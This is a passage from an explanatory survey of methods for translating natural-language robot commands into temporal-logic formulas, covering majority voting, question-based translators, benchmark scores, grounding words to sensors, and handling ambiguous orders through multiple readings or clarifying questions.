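| Visit one object | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Several objects, with things to avoid or conditions | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Strict order or repeated visits | 15 | 15 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Requests that only hint at the goal | 10 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

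In the last row, a user might say that it is Valentine's Day, that they have no date and that they want to watch a romcom. The robot should presumably go to the television.

Writing code eliminated grammatical errors, even for GPT-4o-mini, so every failure in the code columns is a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. This includes all ten of GPT-4o-mini's failures on the hinted goals. In the column without explanations, GPT-4o still wrote valid code but lost six of the fifteen ordering tasks, so a good part of the benefit came from restating the instruction before translating it.

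### Taking a vote

Because any one translation may be wrong, a system can generate many and compare them. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a system for planning robot tasks, has a model restate each command in 20 ways and translate each restatement ten times, which gives 200 formulas. A program called Spot then groups the equivalent formulas, and SELP chooses a formula from the largest group. Without this grouping, G ¬c and ¬F c, which both mean that c never happens, would count as different answers and split the vote.

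One example is a command that whoever visits A must visit B in the next step. Most restatements preserve this meaning, and the translator produces G(A → X B) ∧ G(A → F ¬A), which means that a robot in A must be in B at the next step and must eventually leave A. One restatement instead says to visit A first and B afterwards. Its translation, F(A ∧ F B), requires the robot to visit A, which the user never asked for, but this formula loses the majority vote.

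Voting raised accuracy from 88.4 to 98.0 percent on drone commands and from 87.4 to 95.2 percent on robot arm commands. On two older datasets of sentences from crowd workers, it raised accuracy from 92.7 to 96.6 percent and from 91.0 to 96.0 percent.

Wu and colleagues justify the method by observing that a translator only has to be right more than half the time for a majority vote to be reliable. If each of 200 formulas has an independent 60 percent chance of being correct, the correct ones form a majority more than 99 percent of the time. But the translator has to be right more than half the time on the sentence in question, not just on average across sentences. If it misreads a particular sentence in the same way 60 percent of the time, the vote will almost certainly choose the misreading. The 200 formulas are also not independent, since each restatement produces ten of them.

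Voting removes random errors well but rarely corrects consistent misreadings, which may be why nearly 5 percent of the robot-arm commands still came out wrong after 200 attempts each. It also hides disagreement that a user might want to know about, because it produces a single formula even when a sentence has two reasonable readings.

### Choosing a formula by answering questions

All of these systems generate text. Schön and colleagues doubted this was necessary because a formula consists of a small number of choices from a known list. They built their translator on a System-One model, a recent kind of classifier that reads a text, a question and a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer. Their model, LAYA, has 421 million parameters and runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer small enough to fit on a robot.

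For simple commands, an expert writes the list of questions in advance. "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2" needs four answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is there a place to visit? | Yes |
| Which one? | street_5 |
| Is there a place to avoid? | Yes |
| Which one? | parking_lot_2 |

A fixed program turns "visit" into F and "avoid" into G ¬, then joins the parts with ∧ to give F street_5 ∧ G ¬parking_lot_2. The questions come from patterns like those that Menghi and colleagues collected, so this is close to filling in a form in restricted English, except that the model fills it in. Schön and colleagues modified LAYA to answer all the questions in a single pass over the sentence.

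A list of questions works only for the combinations of patterns that its author expected. In an example from Schön and colleagues, whenever the robot is at street 5, it must from then on avoid parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4. This command nests one pattern (avoiding a place until some event) inside another (reacting to a condition). Patterns can be nested without limit, so no list of questions can cover every combination.

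For such commands, Schön and colleagues build the formula from the outside in. The model receives the command, the unfinished formula and a list of allowed symbols, which are the operators and the names in the command. In each pass, it fills every open position with one symbol.

| Pass | Unfinished formula | Symbols chosen, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ? | G |
| 2 | G ? | → |
| 3 | G(? → ?) | street_5, U |
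| 4 | G(street_5 → (? U ?)) | ¬, house_4 |
| 5 | G(street_5 → (¬? U house_4)) | parking_lot_2 |

After five passes, the formula is G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)). A name fills its position and opens no new ones, ¬ and G each open one, and → and U each open two, so the finished formula is always grammatical. At the sixteenth level, the program allows only names, so the formula has to end there.

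The method cannot undo a choice. If pass 1 produces F instead of G, every later pass builds on the error. Training doesn't prepare the model for this, because the unfinished formulas it trains on are always correct.

### Two ways to be wrong

A translator that chooses from a fixed range of formulas can fail because the right formula is outside the range, or because it picks the wrong one. Schön and colleagues separate the two. Let E be the event that the translator can produce some formula equivalent to the intended one. Then:

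P(correct) = P(E) × P(correct, given E)

The first factor depends only on how the questions are designed. It sets an upper limit on accuracy, just as no one can answer a multiple-choice question correctly if the right answer isn't listed. The second factor depends on training.

On one of their benchmarks, the question list could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas, so P(E) is about 99.4 percent. Measured accuracy was 80.0 percent, which puts the second factor at about 80.5 percent. Adding more questions would therefore gain almost nothing, while better training could gain nearly 20 points. (Schön and colleagues wrote the questions after looking at the reference formulas, which could have inflated the result. On the 452 pairs that they had not used for any design decision, accuracy was 79.1 percent, so the effect seems small.)

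That benchmark, Open APs, is one of three. Each tests something different.

- **Open APs** uses 678 commands from a 2025 dataset by Sundarsingh and colleagues, for a robot that visits numbered places, carries objects and takes photos. The names are not known in advance, and the translator extracts them from the command. Schön and colleagues trained it on 15,000 synthetic commands and kept all 678 real pairs for the test.
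- **Unseen Patterns** has 1,992 sentences about five colours, with eight wordings for each of 249 formulas, based on a 2026 dataset by Bayat and colleagues. No test formula has the same operator structure as any formula in the training data.
- **Mine Rover** has 599 commands for a vehicle that inspects a mine, each combining up to three instances of eleven kinds of pattern. A language model paraphrased the commands to make them sound more like a human operator.

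LTL has no clock, so one of the rover commands sets a time limit using an ordinary proposition, deadline_60, that a timer outside the formula controls. When the rover has placed an explosive charge and has 60 seconds to get away, the rule is G(explosive → (¬deadline_60 U ¬blast_zone)). The rover has to be out of the blast zone before deadline_60 becomes true.

The table gives the percentage of translations that are equivalent to the reference formula. Schön and colleagues used the list of questions for Open APs and Mine Rover, and the level-by-level method for Unseen Patterns.

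| Translator | Open APs | Unseen Patterns | Mine Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.0 | 74.0 | 97.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 88.5 | 73.3 | 96.2 |
| Question-based translator | 80.0 | 66.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model trained on the same data | 80.1 | 52.2 | 83.6 |
| Best small language model without such training | 57.5 | 38.0 | 33.7 |

The two large models had no special training. They received rules and examples in their prompts and ran once each, GPT-6 Astra with low reasoning effort, so their scores could probably go higher. They also run in data centres, so a robot underground with no network connection cannot use them. The question-based translator runs on the Raspberry Pi and takes about a second per command, or seven and a half seconds when it works level by level.

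The small translator's result on Mine Rover is impressive for its size, but the benchmark suits it. Schön and colleagues designed the rover's range of commands and the questions together, so the right answer is always available, and the training commands come from the same pattern families as the test commands. On Open APs, whose dataset other people wrote, the translator is 11 points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

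### Why are new nested formulas the hardest?

The top four translators in the table all have their lowest scores on Unseen Patterns. Part of the reason is that a translator can recognise familiar patterns but has to build new ones from their parts. When Schön and colleagues trained their translator only on the 4,680 sentences from the original dataset, it scored 44.1 percent. They found that in 96 percent of the errors from one training run, the operators were arranged incorrectly. Mixed-up colours were rarely the only problem.

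Adding about 23,500 generated sentences to the training data, with more varied structures but still excluding those in the test, raised accuracy to 66.3 percent. More varied training data evidently helps, but about a third of the formulas were still wrong.

Longer formulas are also more likely to contain an error. The street 5 formula has seven symbols. If each symbol had a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, all seven would be right only about 70 percent of the time.

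Other groups have found the same weakness. Liu and colleagues tested six translation models on three kinds of held-out data. All six did worst when the formula was of a new type rather than a new variation on a familiar one. Wu and colleagues retrained Lang2LTL on a newer model and measured 94.0 percent accuracy on simple street commands but 10.8 percent on their own drone commands, whose formulas were nearly twice as deep.

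Some of the difficulty may lie in the sentences themselves. Chen and colleagues noticed that their randomly generated formulas were sometimes too complicated to describe in English, so they had GPT-3 translate its own English back into a formula and kept that second formula, which tended to be something a person might want. If the English for a nested formula doesn't make clear which condition applies to which, any reader has to guess. But ordinary sentences can also produce nested formulas, and the formula for the sentence about street 5 is five levels deep.

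### Adding times and units

Translating "within five minutes" into seconds requires STL as the target, and the results are considerably worse than the scores so far, none of which involve this step.

In *ReasonSTL* by Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), the sentences come from engineering and mention real quantities. A requirement that an aircraft be above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more at some point within half an hour becomes:

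F[0,1800](altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89)

The translator must choose the right operators and convert minutes to seconds, feet to metres and knots to metres per second. Language models sometimes get these conversions wrong, so Ye and colleagues train a small model to hand each one to an ordinary program and insert the result. The translator must also decide whether "rises above" describes a state or the moment of crossing, a distinction similar to the one between "whenever" and "when" in FRET. In their dataset, the phrase counts as a crossing only if the sentence explicitly describes a change.

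On the English test sentences, the trained model scored 51 percent, Claude Opus 4.7 26 percent and GPT-5.4 22 percent. These scores come from a strict comparison, in which a model's formula must have the same structure as the reference formula, apart from the order of parts joined by "and" or "or". An equivalent formula with a different structure counts as wrong. When people instead checked 100 English translations for meaning, the trained model and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 53 percent. The strict comparison had therefore counted about half of Claude Opus 4.7's correct translations as wrong.

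On about 200 requirements that people wrote without templates, the two scored 54 and 53 percent. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 would probably do better, but in May 2026 a timed requirement had about an even chance of being translated correctly.

### What does a score of 97 percent mean?

With LTL, the usual score is fairer to the translator than a strict comparison of structure. Spot checks the two formulas for equivalence, so harmless differences in notation don't matter. But a translation is still either right or wrong, and some wrong formulas are far more dangerous than others. Here are three single-symbol errors in the street 5 formula, G(street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)):

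| Error | What the robot may do |
|---|---|
| F instead of G | Almost anything. Being somewhere other than street 5 at any one moment satisfies the formula. |
| ¬ left out | Stay away from street 5 for ever, because being there would require it to be in parking lot 2 or house 4 at the same time. |
| Weak until instead of U | Keep out of parking lot 2 indefinitely after visiting street 5, without ever going to house 4. |

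All three count equally against the translator. The first cancels the rule unnoticed. The second makes the robot less useful, but if another part of the command sends it to street 5, the planner will at least report that the task is impossible. The third may well be what the speaker wanted. In the English command, the robot must stay out of the parking lot until it reaches house 4, which isn't obviously an order to go to house 4, but the reference formula requires the trip. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all-or-nothing scoring is crude, but they found that the obvious alternatives, such as counting matching symbols, also have drawbacks.

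A reference formula can itself miss the speaker's meaning. English and colleagues translate "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" as F(red_room ∧ F green_room). If green_room is true when the robot is in the green room, as the name suggests, a robot can satisfy this formula without touching the box. A translator that included the box would get no credit for it. Some of the best models' remaining errors may come from faulty references like this one.

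Even if 97.2 percent of the formulas are correct, a hospital robot that takes 50 orders a day would get one or two wrong ones daily. The planner would carry these out with the same guarantee as the correct ones.

Finally, most of the test sentences are unlike those such a robot would hear. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase descriptions that a program had generated from formulas. Liu and colleagues collected 1,156 commands, expanded them to nearly 50,000 by swapping the letters around, and used GPT-4 to vary the names of places. Even the sentences people wrote can be rather artificial. One of the examples that Chen and colleagues give GPT-3, taken from a pool of volunteers' instructions, is "If (prop_1), don't (prop_2), instead keep (prop_3) until (prop_4)".

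Accuracy often falls as sentences become less like the generated ones. Chen and colleagues' translator lost seven points on the volunteers' sentences. Lang2LTL went from 81.8 percent on its developers' own city commands to 49.4 percent on another group's, written by crowd workers. The question-based translator scored about 99 percent on synthetic rover commands and 95.4 percent on the paraphrases. Rabiei and colleagues' LTLCodeGen is an exception. It scored at least 98.9 percent on both human-written and synthetic sentences across three datasets, with no more than 20 examples in the prompt. But those datasets cover narrow sets of tasks, and the system failed on three of the ten requests that only hinted at a goal. Schön and colleagues describe human-written instructions as scarce and tied to particular systems, and they plan to collect a larger set.

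## How are the words tied to things the robot can sense?

A robot can do the wrong thing even when the translator gets every operator right. For example, the firm part of the nurse's order, F[0,300] d ∧ G[0,300] ¬c, is the formula the nurse needed. But suppose the hospital has one theatre for surgery and another for lectures, each with its own corridor. If the software ties c to the corridor outside the lecture theatre, the planner will prove that the robot stays out of that corridor, and the robot may drive past the operating rooms.

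The other proposition, d, can also be defined incorrectly. It should mean "in room 4 with the medicine", but the robot may have no way to detect medicine. If an engineer therefore defines d as "in room 4", a robot that arrives on time with an empty tray satisfies the formula. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) states that a planner with an incorrect specification "will faithfully optimize for the wrong task".

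Grounding takes three steps:

1. Find the phrases that refer to something, such as "the theatre corridor".
2. Match each phrase to an entry in the robot's own vocabulary, such as in(theatre_corridor).
3. While the robot runs, decide at each moment whether that entry is true.

Finding and matching phrases is easy when people use the robot's own names. For the Open APs benchmark, Schön and colleagues wrote a rule by hand that turns "street 5" into street_5. The rule covers 46 kinds of location and 22 kinds of object. In 98.2 percent of the commands, it found every name that the reference formula needed. Typos and inconsistent names caused the misses. Their mine rover has a fixed list of 36 propositions, including 20 places and eight actions, so its translator only has to choose from the list. Hospital staff are less consistent, and one nurse may say "theatre corridor" where another says "passage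 by surgery".

### Choosing from the robot's vocabulary

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, match looser wording to a typed list of everything that the robot's formulas may mention. They call this list a signature. One for the hospital robot might contain:

- **Types:** place and item
- **Predicates:** in(place), carrying(item) and deliver(item, place)
- **Constants:** room_4, theatre_corridor and lecture_corridor, which are places, and medicine_box and blood_sample, which are items

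For the phrase "take the medicine to room 4", GinSign first chooses the predicate, deliver. In the signature, deliver takes an item and a place, so a program removes all constants of other types. GinSign then picks medicine_box from the items and room_4 from the places, so it cannot produce nonsense such as deliver(room_4, medicine_box).

Choosing in stages also shortens the search. With 40 items and 60 places, the predicate deliver alone has 2,400 combinations of arguments. GinSign compares three predicates, then 40 items, then 60 places, for a total of 103 options.

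BERT, a small language model, makes all of these choices. It is given the phrase and a list of candidates, and it selects one. If the list is too long to process at once, the program splits it, and BERT then chooses among the candidates selected from each part. Because the list is part of the input, an engineer can give GinSign another robot's signature without retraining it.

GinSign assigns every phrase an entry from the signature, even when none fits. If the signature has no predicate for carrying things, "with the medicine" still gets the highest-scoring entry.

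### What happens when nobody supplies the names?

English, Walker and colleagues tested GinSign on VLTL-Bench, a dataset they had introduced in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025). Each of its 43 templates pairs a sentence pattern with a formula, and a program filled them in with actions and objects for a search-and-rescue robot, a traffic-light controller or a warehouse robot. The warehouse is deliberately hard, with 80 kinds of everyday object that the sentences often describe in unexpected words, such as "long chair" for bench and "glass for alcoholic beverage" for wine_glass.

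VLTL-Bench has separate tests for finding the phrases and replacing them with placeholders, translating the resulting sentence into temporal logic, grounding the placeholders, and checking the finished formula against traces. The table gives the best result on each test, in percent, from language models available in 2025.

| Test | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
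| Finding the phrases (average overlap with the correct ones) | 94.4 | 96.6 | 93.1 |
| Translating the skeleton | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Grounding a single phrase | 82.3 | 69.5 | 34.4 |
| Grounding every phrase in a sentence | 68.6 | 51.4 | 13.0 |
| All steps together | 54.4 | 60.1 | 46.2 |

The T5 translator from Chen and colleagues' NL2TL earned the perfect skeleton scores, but about half of the system's formulas were wrong when it also had to do the grounding.

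Part of this drop comes from the prompts. The best grounding scores for search and rescue and for traffic lights came from prompts with nine worked examples but no list of the available names, so the models partly had to guess the robot's names for things. In the later GinSign tests, the models received all the candidates of the right type. GPT-4.1 mini then scored 91 and 95 percent in these two scenarios, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong matches. But it scored only 52 percent in the warehouse, so unfamiliar descriptions are difficult even when the model has the list.

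In the last row of the table, 46.2 percent of the warehouse formulas count as right even though the models grounded every phrase in at most 13.0 percent of the sentences. This is probably because of how English and colleagues check formulas against traces. Each sentence comes with one trace that satisfies the correct formula and one that violates it, and a translation passes if the first trace satisfies it and the second violates it. A wrongly grounded formula can pass this check, and the scores for all steps together are almost identical to the scores on the check alone.

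Suppose the nurse's order came with a good trace, in which the robot delivers the medicine and enters neither corridor, and a bad one, in which it never reaches room 4. A formula that bans the lecture corridor instead of the theatre corridor would pass, because it holds on the good trace and fails on the bad one. Only a trace in which the robot enters the theatre corridor would expose the mistake. Since wrong formulas can pass this way, the true end-to-end accuracy in the warehouse was probably lower than 46.2 percent.

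GinSign does much better. Both it and Lang2LTL, the system that Liu and colleagues tested on city maps, translated every skeleton correctly. When the names had to be right as well, the results were:

| System | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang2LTL | 59.0 | 73.6 | 38.8 |
| GinSign | 93.4 | 98.3 | 95.0 |

Lang2LTL matched nearly every name correctly on its developers' own city data. For each phrase, it chooses the entry with the most similar numerical representation, which probably works better for shops with distinctive names than for a "long chair".

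GinSign had trained on the same three signatures, though. When English and colleagues trained it on two scenarios and tested it on the third, it still chose the right argument 94 to 97 percent of the time, but its score on the stricter measure fell to between 61 and 68 percent. A gap like this usually means a classifier handles common names well and rare ones badly. GinSign also needs a signature that stays fixed while it runs, and it does not yet ground numbers or time limits such as "within five minutes".

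Other recent systems skip this step. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.0 percent accuracy in translating instructions for a drone. The system is given the labelled regions of the drone's surroundings, so the score does not measure how often it would match a pilot's words to the right region.

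### Finding objects that no map lists

An instruction may mention things that aren't in any signature, such as "the whiteboard in front of the green plush toy". LIMP, a system by Quartey and three co-authors, looks for them in pictures the robot has already taken.

Before receiving any instructions, the robot drives through the building and records colour images, depth readings and the position of its camera. The result is a three-dimensional map that contains shapes but no labels. When someone asks the robot to bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it, LIMP does the following:

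1. GPT-4 writes a formula using the predicates near, pick and release. Their arguments can be descriptions, so the whiteboard becomes whiteboard::isinfrontof(green_plush_toy). There are eight such spatial relations, and GPT-4 can nest them to describe a cabinet above the fridge that is next to the stove.
2. A vision model searches the stored images for anything that looks like a whiteboard or a green plush toy, and another model outlines the pixels that belong to each one.
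3. The depth readings and camera positions turn those pixels into points on the map.
4. A program compares every whiteboard with every toy and keeps the whiteboards that are in front of at least one toy.
5. The planner marks the space around each remaining object as a goal, or as off limits if the instruction says to avoid it.

LIMP defines "in front of" as having a smaller x-coordinate by more than a set threshold. Suppose the toy is at x = 5, the whiteboards are at x = 3 and x = 8, and the threshold is half a metre. LIMP keeps only the whiteboard at x = 3. But a person standing at x = 10 and facing the toy would say the whiteboard at x = 8 is in front of it. LIMP always measures from the map's origin, so the robot would take the toy to a different whiteboard from the one this person meant. If there were a second green toy at x = 10, both whiteboards would pass the test.

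Quartey and his co-authors tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments, and about 79 percent of its plans satisfied every constraint. LIMP also succeeded on 79 percent of a group of 39 instructions that combined spatial descriptions with requirements about order or avoidance, compared with 38 percent for each of two methods in which the same language model wrote a list of steps or a program.

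This comparison provides little evidence about grounding because the other systems used LIMP's grounding module. They scored lower because they lacked a formula and a planner that enforces it. Quartey also reports low error rates for the descriptions, but these measure whether the text in the formula matches the correct text, not how often LIMP identified the right object on the map. The grounding module's main source of error is the vision model mistaking one object for another.

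LIMP lets the user check its interpretation before the robot moves. It lists the objects it extracted and uses fixed rules to turn the formula into a series of subgoals in plain English, such as being near the toy without having picked it up yet. The user can accept these or explain what is wrong, in which case GPT-4 writes a new formula. LIMP also shows the located objects on the 3D map, but the user cannot correct them there. The 79 percent success rate is for plans made without user corrections.

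### Is it true right now?

Once the robot is moving, the system has to check whether each proposition holds. For propositions about places, the robot's position on its labelled map is usually enough. But the example robot in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) also has wifi range marked on its map, and if the router breaks, the map will still show the robot as within range.

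Other propositions depend on a sensor and a cut-off. The mine rover's low_battery becomes true when the charge drops below 30 percent.

It is harder to tell whether an action has worked. Quartey points out that a command to close the gripper is not enough evidence that the robot is holding the book. LIMP's planning algorithm nevertheless treats a pick as done once it has added the pick to the plan. Similarly, unless the hospital robot has something like a scale under the tray or a barcode reader, the "with the medicine" part of "in room 4 with the medicine" is only an assumption that somebody loaded the tray and nothing fell off.

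Missed detections are particularly dangerous for rules about avoiding things. Planners commonly treat any fact missing from their description of the world as false. If the camera misses a visitor, "a person is nearby" stays false, and the robot appears to obey the rule about keeping its distance.

A sensible rule can misfire even when the detectors are good. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, presents its safety rules as simple templates but runs a more elaborate set of 20. Taken literally, most of the templates would produce both false alarms and missed violations on real traces. The designers added some of the refinements after audits revealed measurement errors.

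GinSign's scores of 93 to 98 percent measure how well the names in a formula match those in the reference formula. A program wrote the VLTL-Bench traces using those same names, so the scores do not cover any of this. GinSign could correctly choose in(theatre_corridor) even if someone had drawn that region around the wrong corridor.

### What can the user check?

A proof about the robot's behaviour therefore rests on three assumptions, and the user can inspect only the first two.

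| Assumption | How it could fail in the hospital | What LIMP lets the user inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Translation:** the formula says what the order says | The formula bans the corridor only after the delivery | The subgoals in plain English, which the user can correct |
| **Grounding:** each proposition is true exactly when the thing it names is | c refers to the lecture corridor | The located objects on a map, which the user cannot correct |
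| **Robot's model:** the robot and its surroundings behave as the planner expects | The tray tips over on a ramp | Nothing before the run, because only tests and observation can reveal this |

LIMP's map also shows the building as it was when the robot recorded it. If someone has since moved the whiteboard, the robot will go to the wrong place even though the display looks right.

A map with the forbidden corridor highlighted would probably help the nurse more than any explanation of the formula, because anyone who works in the hospital would see at once that it was the wrong corridor. But the map would not reveal that the robot cannot detect medicine, because room 4 would be highlighted correctly. To catch that error, the display would also have to show how the robot determines whether each proposition is true, for example "in room 4: from the map" and "carrying the medicine: assumed".

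## What happens when a sentence has more than one meaning?

Even with a perfect translator and the right corridor on the map, the nurse's order doesn't specify how long the robot must keep out of the theatre corridor. The ban could last the whole five minutes, G[0,300] ¬c, or only until delivery, ¬c U[0,300] d. A robot that delivers at second 200 and drives through the corridor at second 250 breaks the five-minute ban but not the until-delivery one. The later trip does no harm if the nurse wanted to keep the medicine away from contamination, but it might if a patient on a trolley was about to come out of surgery.

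The clause is ambiguous, meaning it has two or more plausible meanings. "Try not to pass close to people" is vague instead, because it leaves a needed value unspecified. To resolve an ambiguity, someone has to choose between readings, which a program can often list, whereas vagueness requires someone to supply a value without a short list to choose from.

| Problem | Example | What is unsettled |
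|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | "Reach B or reach C while avoiding A" | Whether the robot must also avoid A on its way to B |
| Ambiguous reference | "Take the dressing off the tray and throw it away" | Whether "it" is the dressing or the tray |
| Ambiguous start of a time window | "If the alarm rings, stay put for the next 30 seconds" | Whether the 30 seconds start now or when the alarm rings |
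| Vagueness | "Come back soon" | How many seconds "soon" allows |

Restricted English settles some of these questions by rule, though its designers can disagree about the rule, as they do over "unless".

Datasets often record only one reference formula per sentence, which hides the ambiguity. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, record two where both readings are reasonable. Their 1,100 sentences are about what agents can guarantee, such as "Every agent can prevent a breach". This could mean that all the agents can prevent the same breach, or that each can prevent some breach, perhaps a different one.

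Even their careful dataset misses some ambiguity. In one entry, a drone can guarantee that it will return to base, "and the rover can too". The rover could be guaranteeing its own return or the drone's. The entry records only one formula, which uses the same proposition, at_base, for both vehicles, so it doesn't settle which one has to come back.

### Keeping every reading

Fushimi and colleagues built a translator that returns all the readings it finds, with a score for each. Their main example is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A".

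1. A parser works out how the words group into phrases. It keeps up to 40 analyses of the sentence instead of only the best one. In some of them, "while avoiding A" belongs to "reach C". In others, it belongs to "reach B or reach C".
2. Fixed templates turn the words into pieces of formula. "Reach X" becomes F X, "avoid X" becomes G ¬X, "or" becomes ∨, "while" becomes ∧, and "within 10 seconds" supplies the interval [0,10]. The templates never change, so the formulas can differ only because the words are grouped differently.
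3. A program discards incomplete formulas and merges equivalent ones. It adds up the parser's scores for each remaining formula and divides by the total, which gives the formula's probability.

Two formulas remain, where A, B and C mean that the robot is in that region:

| The robot must avoid A | Formula | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only if it goes to C | F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A) | 0.677 |
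| Wherever it goes | F[0,10](B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A | 0.323 |

A robot that crosses A at second 3 and reaches B at second 8 satisfies only the formula in the top row.

Fushimi and colleagues tried their parser-based method on 12 sentences. They counted one reading for each of seven sentences and 14 in total for the other five, which had two to five each. The method produced exactly the expected formulas every time. When asked to list the readings, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking found 11 of the 14. In one mistake, it had the robot start avoiding A only after reaching its last stop. The parser-based method's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the same people chose the sentences, listed the correct readings and wrote the templates.

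The probabilities also need careful interpretation, because the parser scores possible groupings of words without information about what A is. In another test sentence, the robot must reach B within 10 seconds and then C within 15 seconds "while avoiding A". The parser assigns 99 percent to the reading in which the robot avoids A only on the second leg, and 1 percent to the one in which it avoids A on the whole trip. If A is an operating theatre, the speaker very probably means the whole trip, but a system that dropped unlikely readings to keep the list short would discard that reading.

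The method also doesn't keep every reading. For "Reach B within 10 seconds while avoiding A", it returns a single formula, because its template for "avoid" always covers the whole interval. But the sentence could also mean that the robot must avoid A only on its way to B, which would allow it to reach B at second 4 and enter A at second 9. The method cannot represent this ambiguity, which is the same as the one in the nurse's order, because a parser finds ambiguity in how words group together, not in what a word like "avoid" means.

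### Acting on several readings at once

A planner doesn't always have to know which reading is right. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) describes four goals a planner could pursue when it has several formulas, each with a probability. The paper uses LTL, but the same goals make sense for the two formulas above. The last column assumes the robot could also reach B or C without entering A.

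| Goal | What the planner tries to do | Is crossing A on the way to B acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Satisfy the most probable formula | Yes |
| Maximum coverage | Satisfy as many formulas as possible | No |
| Minimum regret | Satisfy formulas with as much total probability as possible | No |
| Chance constrained | Ignore the least likely formulas, up to a chosen risk of failure | Yes at a risk of 35 percent, no at 10 percent |

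Under minimum regret, a plan gains the probability of each formula it satisfies and loses the probability of each formula it doesn't. Crossing A to reach B scores 0.677 − 0.323 = 0.354. Reaching B without crossing A scores 0.677 + 0.323 = 1, the highest possible score, because it satisfies both formulas.

This works because one reading is stricter than the other, so any run that avoids A throughout also satisfies the looser formula. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) gives a similar example of a robot setting a table. There is a 70 percent chance that the robot only has to place the bowl, and a 30 percent chance that it has to place the plate first. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas, so the robot should follow the less likely one.

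The nurse's order has the same structure. If the robot waits in room 4 until the five minutes are over, it satisfies both readings without anyone having to clarify the order. If it makes the delivery at second 200, it then has to wait 101 seconds.

Following the strict reading can sometimes do real harm, for example if the only way out of room 4 leads through the corridor and another patient urgently needs the robot. In other cases, there is no safe compromise between the readings. For instance, a robot that is unsure whether to throw away the dressing or the tray should not throw away both.

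### Asking the user

When the readings call for incompatible behaviour, the obvious solution is to ask. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, describe a system that asks about vagueness first and ambiguity second:

1. A detector looks for missing information and labels it as a missing time ("soon"), a missing number ("speed is high") or missing logic ("speed > 50, brake activates").
2. GPT-4o asks the user about the missing part and rewrites the sentence to include the answer. The system repeats these two steps until the detector finds nothing missing.
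3. Another detector looks for ambiguity, which may be referential (which signal does "it" mean?) or semantic (the words are clear but fit more than one formula).
4. If the detector finds any, GPT-4o writes several candidate formulas and translates each back into English. It compares the English versions, asks the user about the differences and rewrites the sentence. The system then checks for ambiguity again.
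5. A language model translates the final sentence into STL.

Translating the formulas back into English in step 4 makes GPT-4o's questions much more accurate. It correctly identified the ambiguous part in 94.6 percent of its questions when it compared the English versions, but in only 67.1 percent when it compared the formulas directly.

The two kinds of problem overlap more than the steps suggest. "Speed > 50, brake activates" could mean "if the speed is above 50, the brake activates" or "the speed is above 50 and the brake activates", so the sentence could just as well count as ambiguous.

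To train and test the detectors, Fang and colleagues built a dataset called AmbiEval, with 6,000 sentences for vagueness and 3,200 for ambiguity. GPT-4o made the faulty sentences by damaging clear ones, for example by deleting a time limit or replacing a signal's name with "it". Two people with STL experience then confirmed that each ambiguous sentence really had more than one reading. Here is how often different detectors gave the right answer on the test sentences, in percent:

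| Who looked for the problem | Vagueness | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| ClarifySTL's detectors | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| Three computer science students with brief training | 79.3 | 72.0 |
| Best general language model | 67.6 | 54.9 |

The general models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. ClarifySTL's detectors also had the advantage of training on sentences that GPT-4o had damaged in the same ways. But they did about as well on faulty sentences already in two older datasets, DeepSTL and STL-DivEn. The most common fault in both was semantic ambiguity, even though each sentence was supposed to have one correct formula.

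### Do the questions help?

Fang and colleagues compared formulas symbol by symbol and also tested whether each formula gave the same result as the reference formula on a set of sample traces. The table shows the percentage of results that matched.

| System | DeepSTL | STL-DivEn |
|---|---|---|
| ClarifySTL | 82.7 | 84.9 |
| KGST, the best system that asks no questions | 70.3 | 73.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, asking questions | 63.2 | 69.5 |
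| Claude 4 Sonnet, asking no questions | 58.4 | 71.3 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that systems that ask questions do better than systems that don't. Their results support this for ClarifySTL but not for asking in general, which helps only if the system asks about the right thing. When they tested five general language models with and without questions, asking improved all five on DeepSTL but made all five worse on STL-DivEn.

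Ten people answered the questions in these tests. With their answers, ClarifySTL produced a correct formula for 91.5 to 98.4 percent of the faulty sentences, depending on the dataset and the kind of fault. The general models that asked questions were correct on 58.3 to 82.4 percent.

All ten participants had at least three years of experience with STL, so they knew what details a formula needs. They hadn't written the sentences themselves. A program generated the ones in DeepSTL from templates, and language models wrote most of those in STL-DivEn, so the answers couldn't be compared with what a speaker meant. When two participants answered questions about the same sentence, the resulting formulas matched 87.2 percent of the time. The study therefore shows that experts can use the questions to complete a sentence, usually in the same way, but not how well a nurse could use them to explain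 what she wants.

### An example that goes wrong

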